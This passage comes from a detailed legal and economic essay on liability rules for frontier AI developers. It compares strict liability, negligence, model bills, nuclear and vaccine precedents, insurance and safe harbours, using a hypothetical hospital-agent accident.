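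Strict liability, like negligence, might not cover the hospital's lost revenue. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied it to activities that threaten injury and property damage, not financial loss or data theft, though he can imagine courts extending it to those harms.

### Fairness and the case for strict liability

The fairness argument is almost as old as Rylands. In Powell v Fall (1880), sparks from a steam traction engine set fire to a haystack beside the road. The engine's owner had obeyed the statutory rules and was not negligent, but he still had to pay. The court said, in a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, that an owner who profits from a dangerous machine ought to pay for the damage it does, and that a machine whose earnings cannot cover the damage ought not to operate. LawAI, a legal research institute, published a similar argument that strict liability for AI merely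 makes developers pay for the harm they cause and the risks they create.

In an influential 1972 article, the legal scholar George Fletcher explained the principle in terms of reciprocity. Drivers endanger one another about equally, so it is fair to make them pay only when they are careless. A blaster imposes a much greater risk on the neighbours than they impose on him. Like the neighbours, the hospital's patients put the developer at no comparable risk, and they receive none of its profits. They may benefit from the agent through cheaper or more reliable hospital software, but that does not explain why the few who are injured should bear the losses from an agent that benefits everyone.

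*Just Strict Liability* offers a different account of what makes liability fair. It argues that dynamite and algorithms cannot notice people and adjust to avoid hurting them as a human would. Someone who replaces his own conduct with such a thing therefore wrongs the people it injures, even if using it was reasonable and the risk was low. Negligence is still the right rule when AI only assists a person who stays in control. Under this theory, liability would be strict for an agent that replaces a hospital technician, but not for software that advises one. But the theory also covers many automated machines that nobody considers abnormally dangerous, and it may apply more naturally to the client that replaced its technicians than to the developer that built the agent.

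Weil also argues that legislators can adopt strict liability without first settling how dangerous AI is. Experts disagree deeply on that question, which makes it hard to agree on safety regulations in advance, but under strict liability developers pay only for injuries that actually happen. He also emphasises harm to third parties, such as the hospital's patients, who cannot influence the developer by switching products as unhappy users can. The argument about expert disagreement works better for a statute than for the common-law doctrine, because a judge applying section 20 has to decide whether the risk is highly significant, a point on which experts disagree.

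Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that some AI systems already pass the six-factor test. She thinks AI's opacity makes it hard for a claimant to establish what the developer had a duty to foresee, and that strict liability would remove this problem. Her example is a tool that helped hospitals decide which patients needed extra care but favoured White patients over Black patients. The example is questionable because this kind of bias seems to reflect a failure of care, which negligence law can address. Researchers who studied a tool of this kind in 2019 traced the bias to its use of past spending as a measure of illness, and found that a better measure removed most of it. Henson would also drop the factors on common usage and location, so even she does not think the existing test suits AI.

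### General-purpose technology and the problem of drawing lines

Technology companies object that AI is the wrong kind of activity for this doctrine. Gilrein (2026), testifying against a Rhode Island bill for the industry association TechNet, said strict liability typically applies to inherently dangerous activities, not to general-purpose technologies that nearly every sector uses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI with electricity and argues that a power company may be liable if a badly maintained line causes a fire, but that suing it because a customer misused electricity would make no sense. This is a good argument against holding developers liable for every crime their users commit. The hospital accident is closer to the fire, since the harm came from the system itself.

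Ramakrishnan considers a narrower rule that would apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new pathogens. The ability to send emails efficiently would not count, even though criminals can use it to spread malware. He thinks the line would often be hard to draw. A court might call a model's ability to attack critical infrastructure on its own abnormally dangerous, but it would then have to decide whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code also counts, and then the ability to find flaws in simple code. Ramakrishnan says these abilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause, so the court would have to make the same judgments as in a negligence case, but less openly.

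Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to become common as more companies, including foreign ones, learn to build them. He cites an April 2026 prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that open-source Chinese models would match Anthropic's newest hacking capabilities within a year and a half. If Clark is right, some capabilities that seem exceptional now may soon be in common usage. Ramakrishnan objects more broadly that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although much of the benefit goes to other people.

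A legislature could instead follow *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes strict liability for creating and operating systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous. Ordinary fault-based liability would apply to systems that are weak, meaning roughly below expert level at their intended tasks, or passive, meaning they can do little without a person's direct control. The hospital agent is clearly not passive, so to avoid strict liability its developer would have to argue that it is weak. The proposal avoids sorting individual skills into dangerous and safe ones, but it could still cover a highly capable agent whose only job is to book flights.

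### A model bill for catastrophic harm

Another way to draw the line is by the size of the accident. Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would have state legislatures declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would then be strictly liable if a model caused any one of four kinds of harm:

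- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over 12 months. The bill covers models that can work in at least two areas of human thinking and could cause harm on this scale. After an accident, the model's ability to cause such harm is easy to prove because the harm has already happened. The developer must also have done at least one training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure that each legislature could change. Because this threshold applies to the developer, the bill can also cover smaller models from the same company.

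The size requirement creates a sharp cut-off. If the hospital accident killed 40 patients and seriously injured 300, neither figure would be high enough. Property damage might not exceed $1 billion either, since much of the $2 billion could be lost revenue. The patients would then have to persuade a court that the hospital's network was critical infrastructure. If they failed, they could still sue for negligence or product liability, both of which the bill leaves in place.

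If the accident did qualify, the bill would give the patients a strong claim in all four cases. As under the institute's product liability bill, a developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The patients could recover their full damages from any frontier developer that had contributed to the model, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. Clients and end users would be exempt, and a developer could not shift the cost to its client by contract. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm, and only for five years after release. The bill has no foreseeability limit for models that stay on the developer's servers, so a developer with a closed model would probably be worse off in Case 1 than one that had published its weights.

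The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, cites the difficulty of proving negligence from outside the company and describes catastrophic AI risk as the kind that the law has "always treated as abnormally dangerous". That description overstates the precedents. Courts have rarely extended the category, and no general rule yet covers software, so the bill is better understood as a proposal to change the law.

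### Nuclear power as a precedent

Congress has already written special liability rules for one dangerous technology, nuclear power. In 1954 it first allowed private companies to use nuclear energy, but insurers would not cover the largest possible accidents. In response, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined compulsory insurance with a limit on total liability. Every licensed operator must buy insurance for its own plant. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator in the country must pay a share of the excess, up to a fixed amount each. In recent years, the two layers have together provided roughly $16 billion in coverage.

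The operator's cover also pays if a supplier or builder was at fault, so victims do not have to work out which company to pursue. Lawyers call this channelling. Many other countries go further and make the operator the only party victims can sue.

The American system for nuclear accidents does not always impose strict liability. Operators have to give up their usual defences only if the government declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", in which case claimants need to prove only causation and damage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power, did not qualify.

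Henson wants a similar two-layer system for AI companies, together with strict liability. She argues that the developers of both technologies have acknowledged that their products might do enormous harm that nobody fully understands. She also argues that a cap would let the AI industry grow while victims received compensation quickly. Suppose five frontier developers each had to carry $500 million in insurance and share any larger loss equally. After the hospital accident, the responsible developer's insurer would pay the first $500 million, and each of the five companies would pay $300 million toward the rest.

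The comparison with nuclear power has limits. A reactor has one licensed operator and a known location, while thousands of people may run copies of a model whose weights are public. Insurers can draw on decades of engineering knowledge when they inspect a power station, but they have nothing comparable for frontier models. Under a cap, victims of the worst accident might not receive full compensation unless Congress voted more money. The Future of Life Institute's bill has neither a cap nor compulsory insurance, so victims could claim more but would be less certain that the developer could pay.

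### Rhode Island's test of the agent's conduct

Rhode Island legislators tried to avoid the question of whether AI is abnormally dangerous. Weil helped design their bill, S0358, which Senator Victoria Gu introduced in February 2025. The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would make a developer strictly liable if its model injured someone who was not a user, and if the same conduct by "an adult human of sound mind" would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. The bill excluded defamation and covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, along with versions derived from them.

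Some torts and crimes depend on what a person intended or knew. For these, the bill would have presumed that the model had whatever mental state a human acting the same way would probably have had. The developer could have tried to rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that AI cannot have mental states.

The developer would have a defence if it proved that the model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. It would not be strictly liable for the hospital accident if a careful technician could have made the same mistake. If only a careless technician would have shut down the network, the developer would have to pay, however well it had tested the agent. Liability under the bill is therefore strict for the developer but still depends on fault in the agent's conduct. The bill could help the patients even in Case 1, because they would not have to prove that the developer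 could have foreseen the failure.

The bill might not have covered Case 2, however, because it applied only if neither the client nor any company that had modified the model intended the harmful conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. Researchers had already documented the failure, so the developer could argue that a well-informed client should have expected it. If that argument succeeded, the patients would lose their strict liability claim against the developer and might have to sue the client for negligence.

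The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025), which represents 6,280 businesses, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee to oppose the proposal. AI Frontiers published a critique warning that different liability laws in dozens of states would be hardest on small companies. Weil replied that strict liability creates less of a patchwork than other rules because companies don't have to follow a separate compliance procedure in each state. According to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025), a Senate committee held the bill for further study on 18 March, and it died on 20 June.

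Representatives tried again with H8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). The new bill has no size threshold and covers injured users as well as bystanders. It also largely fixes the problem in Case 2, because the client's role now defeats the claim only if the client intended the conduct or was negligent. Gilrein objected that the bill's definition of a developer was too broad and would discourage open-source work.

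The new version is much more favorable to developers in one respect, because it would give them an "absolute defense", even against common-law claims, if the model met the human standard of care. Suppose the developer in Case 4 knew that its agent sometimes shut down networks, but proved that a careful technician would have made the same mistake on the day of the accident. The patients would then lose their ordinary negligence claim too, even though the company had not disclosed the failed test. BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) lists the bill's last action as a committee recommendation on 26 March to hold it for further study.

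## How each rule changes safety effort, disclosure and innovation

### Care and activity when courts make no mistakes

Liability rules also influence what developers do before any accident, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, made the standard economic comparison of the two main rules. He assumed that the legal system costs nothing to run and that courts can always tell whether someone took due care. The argument also requires that injurers can pay for all the harm they cause.

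Under strict liability, a developer pays for its precautions and for any harm. It therefore chooses the spending on care, x, that minimises x + p(x)h, where h is the harm from an accident and p(x) is the chance of one at that level of spending. In the earlier two-test example, the total is $20 million with no test, $18 million with the first test and $24 million with both, so the developer runs only the first. Under negligence, a court using Hand's formula requires the same test. A developer that runs it spends $10 million and owes nothing, while one that skips it faces $20 million in expected liability, so negligence leads to the same level of care as strict liability.

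Negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the remaining $8 million of expected loss, and this affects which releases go ahead. Suppose a release is worth $5 million to the developer after it has paid for the test. Under negligence, the developer releases the agent unless courts also review the decision to release. If it does, society is $3 million worse off on average, because the victims' expected loss exceeds the developer's gain. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $3 million, so it holds the agent back.

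Under negligence, a careful truck driver has no financial reason to count the added risk of a longer, scenic route, and a careful developer likewise has none to count the risk of the release. Shavell explains that liability affects how much business firms do through their prices. If taxi drivers have to pay for accidents, they raise their fares and carry fewer passengers. If 100 clients used the agent, strict liability would add about $80,000 to each client's price, and some would decide the agent was no longer worth it.

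The argument works best for accidents between strangers that only the injurer can prevent. The hospital accident is close to that, since patients can do little about a network failure. Where victims can also reduce the risk, compensating them in full gives them less reason to cut back on their own risky activities. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentives. Unlike the patients, the client deals with the developer directly. If it knows the risk, it will treat any losses it has to bear as part of the agent's price, so the choice of rule matters less.

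Shavell later argued, in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), that strict liability should also improve care, because courts cannot check every precaution. A construction company may keep using an old crane if it thinks nobody could prove that it needed a new one. A developer may likewise give its engineers too little time to read an agent's logs, and a claimant would struggle to prove how much time was reasonable. Under strict liability she doesn't have to, because the developer pays even if the time was reasonable.

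Shavell would apply strict liability to every highly dangerous activity, whether or not it is common. He thinks exempting common activities is perverse because their dangers harm people most often. If courts agreed, developers could not escape strict liability merely because most hospitals used AI agents.

### Benefits that the developer cannot collect

Strict liability is less attractive if a release also benefits people who do not pay for it. Suppose outsiders gain $6 million from the release in the example, perhaps because other hospitals can use the agent's repairs to shared software. The release is now worth a net $3 million to society (5 + 6 − 8). Strict liability still deters it, because the developer pays for the harm and cannot collect the outsiders' gain.

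Ramakrishnan thinks this objection is especially strong for general-purpose models because their benefits spread so widely. Shavell responds to the objection by proposing a subsidy. In his example, each blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and gives outsiders $1,000 of benefits, so the price of blasting should rise by $4,000. Negligence does not raise the price, while strict liability raises it by $5,000, so combining strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy produces the right increase.

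The same reasoning gives these results for the agent:

| Outsiders' gain | Value of release to society | Negligence, release not reviewed | Strict liability | Strict liability with matching subsidy | Negligence, release reviewed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$3 million | Released | Held back | Held back | Held back |
| $6 million | $3 million | Released | Held back | Released | Released |

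Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such a subsidy. Estimating the outside benefits of cars would be hard enough, and a general-purpose model has far more uses, many of them unpredictable. Shavell's *The Corrective Tax versus Liability* explains that taxes on harmful activities work badly when the state cannot account for everything that affects expected harm, whereas strict liability requires only that courts measure the harm that actually occurs. This strengthens Ramakrishnan's objection, because a subsidy for expected benefits has the same weakness as the tax.

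Ramakrishnan also argues that a general subsidy would not change how developers design their models. Suppose letting a model answer questions about medicine doses earns the developer $1 million, benefits users and others by a further $10 million, and causes $4 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer loses $3 million by allowing the answers. If it receives a $50 million annual subsidy whether or not the model answers, it will still train the model to refuse.

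Weil has proposed grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders. These would help with decisions such as whether to build a diagnostic model at all. But Ramakrishnan thinks a subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and that such a subsidy would take great expertise to administer and is unlikely to pass a legislature.

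A negligence rule also faces the measurement problem. If courts refuse to review releases, as Weil expects, the harmful release in the table's first row goes ahead. If they do review them, a jury needs the same $6 million estimate as the subsidy agency. The jury's task is narrower because it reviews one disputed decision with evidence from both sides, but it makes the estimate after an accident.

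Shavell accepts that, without a subsidy, the better rule depends partly on the sizes of the harm and the outside benefit. Strict liability looks better for an agent that mainly saves its clients money, since the outside benefit may be small, while negligence looks better for a model that helps thousands of independent researchers. *The Domain of Torts* argues that tort law already works somewhat like this, with the form of liability depending on whether an activity's benefit is private or public. A frontier model is hard to classify under that theory because it usually produces both kinds of benefit.

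### Harm too large for the developer to pay

Both rules have less effect if the developer cannot pay for the harm it causes. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) gives Shavell's formula for this situation. A strictly liable injurer whose assets y are less than the harm h minimises x + p(x)y, where x is its spending on care and p(x) is the probability of an accident. It ignores any harm it could not pay for, so an injurer with fewer assets spends less on care.

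Ramakrishnan considers this a reason to prefer negligence. Under strict liability, if a trillion-dollar accident would bankrupt a developer, it has no further reason to avoid a five-trillion-dollar one. Under negligence, extra care might persuade a jury that the company was not at fault, which would save it. He adds that the company's lawyers could use this argument when pressing its executives for more testing.

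In his numerical example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe and can adopt one of three safety regimes to reduce that chance. The last two columns show the cost of each regime plus the expected harm, first for society and then for a developer that can lose only its assets.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's total cost under strict liability |
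|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced regime if courts require it. Complying costs $50 million and leaves the developer owing nothing, while its best alternative, the basic regime, costs $60 million including expected liability. Compared with strict liability, expected harm falls by $1 billion and safety spending rises by $40 million.

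But under Hand's formula, the developer should adopt the comprehensive regime, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million of expected harm. If courts require that regime, complying costs the developer $200 million, while the basic regime still costs it $60 million. The developer would therefore choose the basic regime and risk bankruptcy, as it would under strict liability. In this example, negligence does better than strict liability only if courts require less care than the formula implies.

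Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes, but his figures support this only for the advanced regime. Guaranteed immunity is worth no more than $60 million to this developer, so no negligence standard could make it spend $200 million on safety. Under negligence, the comprehensive regime becomes worthwhile only if the company has more than $30 billion to lose. The threshold under strict liability is $37.5 billion.

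Shareholders in the largest developers have far more than $5 billion at stake, so the problem is most serious for smaller companies and for accidents even larger than this one. It can also arise in the hospital example. Under negligence, a developer with $1.3 billion would run the $10 million test, because skipping it would bring an expected liability of $13 million. Under strict liability it would skip the test, because the test and the expected liability that remained after it would total $15.2 million, more than the $13 million expected from skipping it. A developer with less than $1 billion would skip the test under either rule.

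Negligence therefore has a limited advantage when developers might go bankrupt. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* concludes that the answer is safety regulation before any harm occurs. Ramakrishnan also calls for such regulation and describes liability alone as inadequate for governing frontier AI.

### Looking for unknown dangers

A developer can take precautions against a specific danger only after somebody has discovered it, so liability should also give developers a reason to look. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that in his model, strict liability leads injurers to do the right amount of research. Negligence does so only if courts hold injurers to the standard of someone who did that much research. If courts ignore the decision to do research, injurers can do too much or too little.

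Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has a flaw nobody has thought of, and a 5 per cent chance that such a flaw would cause the $2 billion accident. The expected loss is $10 million. Research costing $2 million would find any flaw, and a $3 million repair would remove it, so the expected cost of research and repair is $2.3 million. A strictly liable developer does the research. If negligence covers only known dangers, the developer saves money by not looking, because it owes nothing while it is ignorant and would have to pay for the repair if it found a flaw.

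A court can correct this by asking whether a reasonable developer would have done the research, which is the "should have known" part of the negligence standard. But claimants would struggle to prove what the research would have found if nobody has done it. Strict liability also loses much of its advantage if it covers only foreseeable risks. The European development-risk defence can also discourage research, because a developer that discovers a risk can no longer use the defence for it.

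Even a perfect liability rule would leave companies doing too little research, because one company's discovery also helps its competitors. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016) makes this point about research into whether a precaution is worth its cost. If five developers each face $10 million in expected losses from an unknown flaw, research costing $30 million is worthwhile for them as a group but not for any one of them. This gives courts another reason not to rely on industry custom, because a whole industry may lack a precaution that no single company had enough reason to study.

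### Testing, disclosure and evidence of causation

Liability can also discourage a company from gathering evidence about dangers it already suspects. In a 1997 article about toxic products, which Ramakrishnan cites, Wendy Wagner argued that the rules on causation encourage manufacturers to remain ignorant. Someone who falls ill after exposure to a chemical must usually prove that the chemical can cause the illness, and may have no proof if the manufacturer never studied the question.

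Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve this. A company that pays regardless of fault has less reason to hide its mistakes, but evidence of misconduct would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability could also make the causation problem worse. A claimant often needs mainly to prove that the model caused the harm, so the developer has more to lose by creating evidence that it did.

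Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between publishing a model's weights and hosting the model with usage logs. Suppose criminals would do $20 million of expected harm with the hosted model, and victims could trace 90 per cent of it to the developer. With published weights, the expected harm would rise to $30 million, but victims could trace only 40 per cent. A developer strictly liable for such misuse would expect to pay $18 million for the hosted model and $12 million for the published one, so it would have an incentive to choose the more dangerous release. A negligence rule can reverse that incentive, because a careful developer may owe nothing for the hosted model, while choosing the riskier release could be a breach.

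Strict liability, like the malfunction doctrine, gives claimants less reason to search a developer's files, because they need not prove fault. A 2022 article by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, which Ramakrishnan cites, uses this point to argue for negligence. What claimants find can damage a company's reputation, and Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies in which this damage deterred companies more than lawsuit payouts did. He also cites a 2016 article that found private litigants had helped bring about car recalls. The prospect of higher damages may still lead claimants to search, which would keep the difference between strict liability and negligence modest.

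Makers of cars and chemicals also face regulators that can demand tests and impose penalties, which partly offsets the temptation not to look for hazards. Frontier developers face no comparable American regulator, although California and New York now require some disclosure. Neither liability rule reliably rewards candour. In Case 4, a developer that tells its client about the failed test lowers the chance of an accident and of punitive damages, but it may lose the sale.

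### Standards that nobody can predict

Shavell's 1980 comparison assumes that a developer knows what a court will require. In 1986, Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that uncertainty about the legal standard can lead people to take too much care or too little. They may take too much because extra care lowers the chance that a court will find fault, or too little because a careless person may still escape liability.

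The hospital example can show both effects. The first test costs $10 million, and a developer that skips it faces $20 million in expected harm claims. If the developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a jury would blame it for skipping the test, its expected liability falls to $8 million, and it saves money by not testing. Suppose instead that it has run the test and is considering another precaution, which costs $5 million and prevents only $3 million of expected harm. If there is a 70 per cent chance that a jury would call that precaution necessary, skipping it carries $5.6 million in expected liability, so the developer pays for it even though society would be better off without it.

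It is hard to say which effect is stronger for frontier AI. A developer may expect many claims to fail on duty or causation, but hindsight makes juries more likely to find fault. A strictly liable developer can largely ignore how a jury might judge its testing, because it must pay for the harm either way. This is one of the better arguments for strict liability while the standard of care is still unsettled, at least for developers that can afford to pay.

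### What studies of innovation have found

Critics of AI liability often say it would hold back innovation. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball warns that liability could bring the software industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt", and he lists technologies that developed with limited exposure to lawsuits, including Covid vaccines, rocket launches and internet platforms. These examples are suggestive, but cars and medicines have also changed greatly under American product liability, and he gives no data comparing protected industries with exposed ones.

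In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared companies' expected product liability costs with their research and development spending and new product introductions. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more innovation. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 per cent. At very high levels of liability, the effect became negative.

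A likely explanation is that moderate liability rewards companies for designing safer products, while very high liability drives them out of the market. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* cites Viscusi and Moore's study when warning that liability may harm innovation, but the study also found evidence that liability can encourage it. The companies in the study differed in other respects, so it cannot establish cause and effect as firmly as an experiment could.

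Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo came closer to an experiment in a study of medical implants. In 1990, a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt after its products failed, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for them. Suppliers of similar materials suddenly faced a much larger risk of lawsuits, and some stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies before and after 1990. Implant patenting fell by about a third relative to the other technologies, while the suppliers' patenting of materials did not change significantly.

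The suppliers earned little from implants compared with what a lawsuit could cost, so they had good reason to leave the market even though patients valued the implants highly. A frontier developer might likewise stop serving hospitals if they accounted for a small part of its revenue but a large part of its liability. This supports Ramakrishnan's worry that strict liability could distort which markets developers enter. But the suppliers made a raw material and had little control over the implants' design, whereas a frontier developer can change its agent's behaviour and permissions.

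Two other studies by Galasso and Luo found that public alarm or the threat of liability can encourage safer technology. In the first, there was less patenting of medical devices in American states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, perhaps because hospitals had less reason to buy equipment that reduced accidents. In the second, news in 2009 that scanners had given patients excessive radiation led to more patents for technologies that lower the dose. The second study measured the effect of public concern about risk, not of a change in liability law.

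The Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, carried out the best-known study of the European development-risk defence for the European Commission in 2004. The study concluded that the defence helped preserve incentives to innovate and kept insurance costs stable, and that without it, companies in high-risk industries would find it hard to insure against undiscoverable defects. It relied heavily on the opinions of businesses and insurers, which have an interest in keeping the defence. Finland and Luxembourg removed the defence, but they are of limited use as a comparison because they are small countries whose companies sell mostly abroad, under other countries' rules.

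None of these studies measured how liability affects developers of general-purpose AI. They give some reason to expect that moderate liability would encourage safety research, and to worry about liability that is very large compared with what a developer earns from a particular use. They do not show how much liability would be too much for a frontier developer.

### Insurance

Insurance can compensate victims even if a developer goes bankrupt. It can also make the developer less careful, because the insurer will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this problem. Insurers can charge careful companies less, make companies pay part of each loss, inspect their safety practices or refuse to cover them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he says it did not fund the research.

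Suppose, in Ramakrishnan's insolvency example, that the law required enough insurance to bring the money available to victims to $50 billion, and that the insurer set a premium that accurately reflected the developer's safety regime. Under strict liability, the comprehensive regime would now cost the developer $250 million in total, compared with $300 million for the advanced regime and $510 million for the basic one. The developer would choose the comprehensive regime, which it would not do under either liability rule alone. If the insurer charged the same premium for every regime, the developer would go back to the basic one.

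The insurer would therefore have to understand frontier safety well enough to price the risk, and would need reliable information about the developer's conduct. Lando points out in *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule* that strict liability can make this information harder to get, because victims who do not have to prove fault may have no reason to report what the injurer did. Trout nevertheless finds that no-fault liability works best with insurance, particularly if the law makes one party responsible for the whole loss.

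Trout doubts that the market will produce the right kind of insurance on its own. He proposes requiring the few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through a specialised mutual insurer they would own together. Each developer would then have a reason to care about the others' safety. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Ball, who thinks liability does little to deter catastrophic risks, also sees collective insurance as a possible long-term answer.

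Insurers have so far offered limited cover and are adding exclusions. Trout notes that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses from a single AI provider's mistake.

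Some insurers do sell AI cover. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began insuring businesses against losses from chatbot errors. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. The full $300 million would pay for only 15 per cent of the $2 billion hospital loss.

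## Safe harbours and immunities for good-faith conduct

A developer that cannot buy enough insurance may ask a legislature for protection instead. A statute can protect a developer that tried to prevent harm in four main ways:

- The developer is liable only for recklessness or intentional harm.
- The developer is immune if it followed set procedures, such as publishing a safety plan.
- Courts presume that the developer took reasonable care, and the claimant can try to prove otherwise.
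- Victims cannot sue the developer, but a fund compensates them.

The table shows who would pay the hospital's patients under each design, assuming that the developer met the statute's conditions.

| | Liable only if reckless | Immune if it followed procedures | Presumed careful | Immune, with a fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Nobody | Nobody | Probably nobody | The fund |
| Case 2 | Nobody | Nobody | The developer, if patients prove it left out a worthwhile precaution | The fund |
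| Case 3 | Usually nobody | Nobody, unless the procedures required the missing test | The developer, if patients prove it should have run the test | The fund |
| Case 4 | The developer | Depends on whether the procedures required disclosure | The developer | The fund, and perhaps the developer if the statute has exceptions |

### Why a recklessness threshold protects carelessness

Under the American Law Institute's restatement on physical harm, a person is reckless only if they know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to others in the same position. A precaution against the risk must also be so small a burden, compared with the risk, that failing to take it shows indifference.

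The developer in Case 4 meets both parts, because it had seen the agent fail and could have warned the client at almost no cost. The developer in Case 3 probably meets neither. It had not seen the failure, and although a $10 million test that saves $12 million is worth running, $10 million is hardly a slight burden. A recklessness threshold would therefore excuse this developer even though it was plainly negligent.

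The threshold would also let a developer skip that test without owing the victims anything, which would save the developer $10 million and raise the victims' expected loss from $8 million to $20 million. Running the test could even hurt the developer, because after a bad result it would have to make an expensive repair or face a charge of recklessness. Courts could treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness, but the victims would need evidence of it, such as a message showing that a manager rejected the test for fear of the result.

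Many American states use a similar threshold to protect passers-by who give first aid. The threshold makes sense for these volunteers because they have no time to prepare and earn nothing. Those reasons don't apply to a frontier developer, which has months to prepare and sells what it makes.

### Vaccines and compensation without fault

The best-known American scheme that combines immunity with a compensation fund is the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Lawsuits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had led two of its three American makers to leave the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

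Under the Act, an injured person must first claim against the government in a special federal procedure. She does not have to prove fault. If her injury appears in an official table and began within the listed time, she does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it either. Awards cover medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. A tax on each vaccine dose funds them, at 75 cents for each disease the dose protects against. The programme has paid more than $5 billion.

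Someone who rejects the programme's decision can still sue the manufacturer, but not over side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the manufacturer prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. The Supreme Court interpreted that word in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011). Hannah Bruesewitz had seizures soon after a vaccination at six months old and was left with lasting disabilities. The government removed her condition from the table a month before her family filed their claim, and they lost. They then sued, arguing that her injuries were avoidable because the company could have made a safer vaccine. The Court held, by six votes to two, that the Act bars every claim about a vaccine's design, even if a safer design existed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that this left nobody to make manufacturers improve their designs as science advanced.

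On that reading, the Act protects even a company that carelessly ignored a safer design, much as a recklessness threshold protects the developer in Case 3. A company that hid a known danger, as in Case 4, could still face a claim over its warnings. The Bruesewitz family received no compensation for Hannah's injuries from either the fund or their lawsuit, so a fund can leave victims unpaid. The separate federal programme for Covid-19 vaccines is much less generous, and by mid-2025 it had paid only a few dozen of roughly 14,000 Covid claims.

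A fund for AI accidents would be harder to run than one for vaccine injuries. Nobody could write a table of typical injuries for a general-purpose agent, and the losses would be rare and enormous, unlike vaccine claims, which are mostly modest and steady. Suppose five developers each release one maintenance agent a year after running the first test. A levy equal to the expected loss of $8 million per release would collect $40 million a year. The fund would need 50 years to save enough for one $2 billion accident, so the government would have to guarantee the shortfall if an accident happened sooner.

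A flat levy would also charge developers the same amount whether or not they ran the test. The fund could correct this by paying the patients first and then suing negligent developers to recover the money. The parties would again have to argue about fault, but the patients would not have to wait for the result.

### Anti-terrorism technology

After the attacks of September 2001, companies feared ruinous lawsuits if a product such as a bomb detector failed. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which offers sellers of anti-terrorism technology two levels of protection. If the Department of Homeland Security designates a technology, the seller's liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, and victims cannot obtain punitive damages. If the department also certifies the technology, courts presume that the seller has a complete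 defence. Claimants can rebut that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving information to the department.

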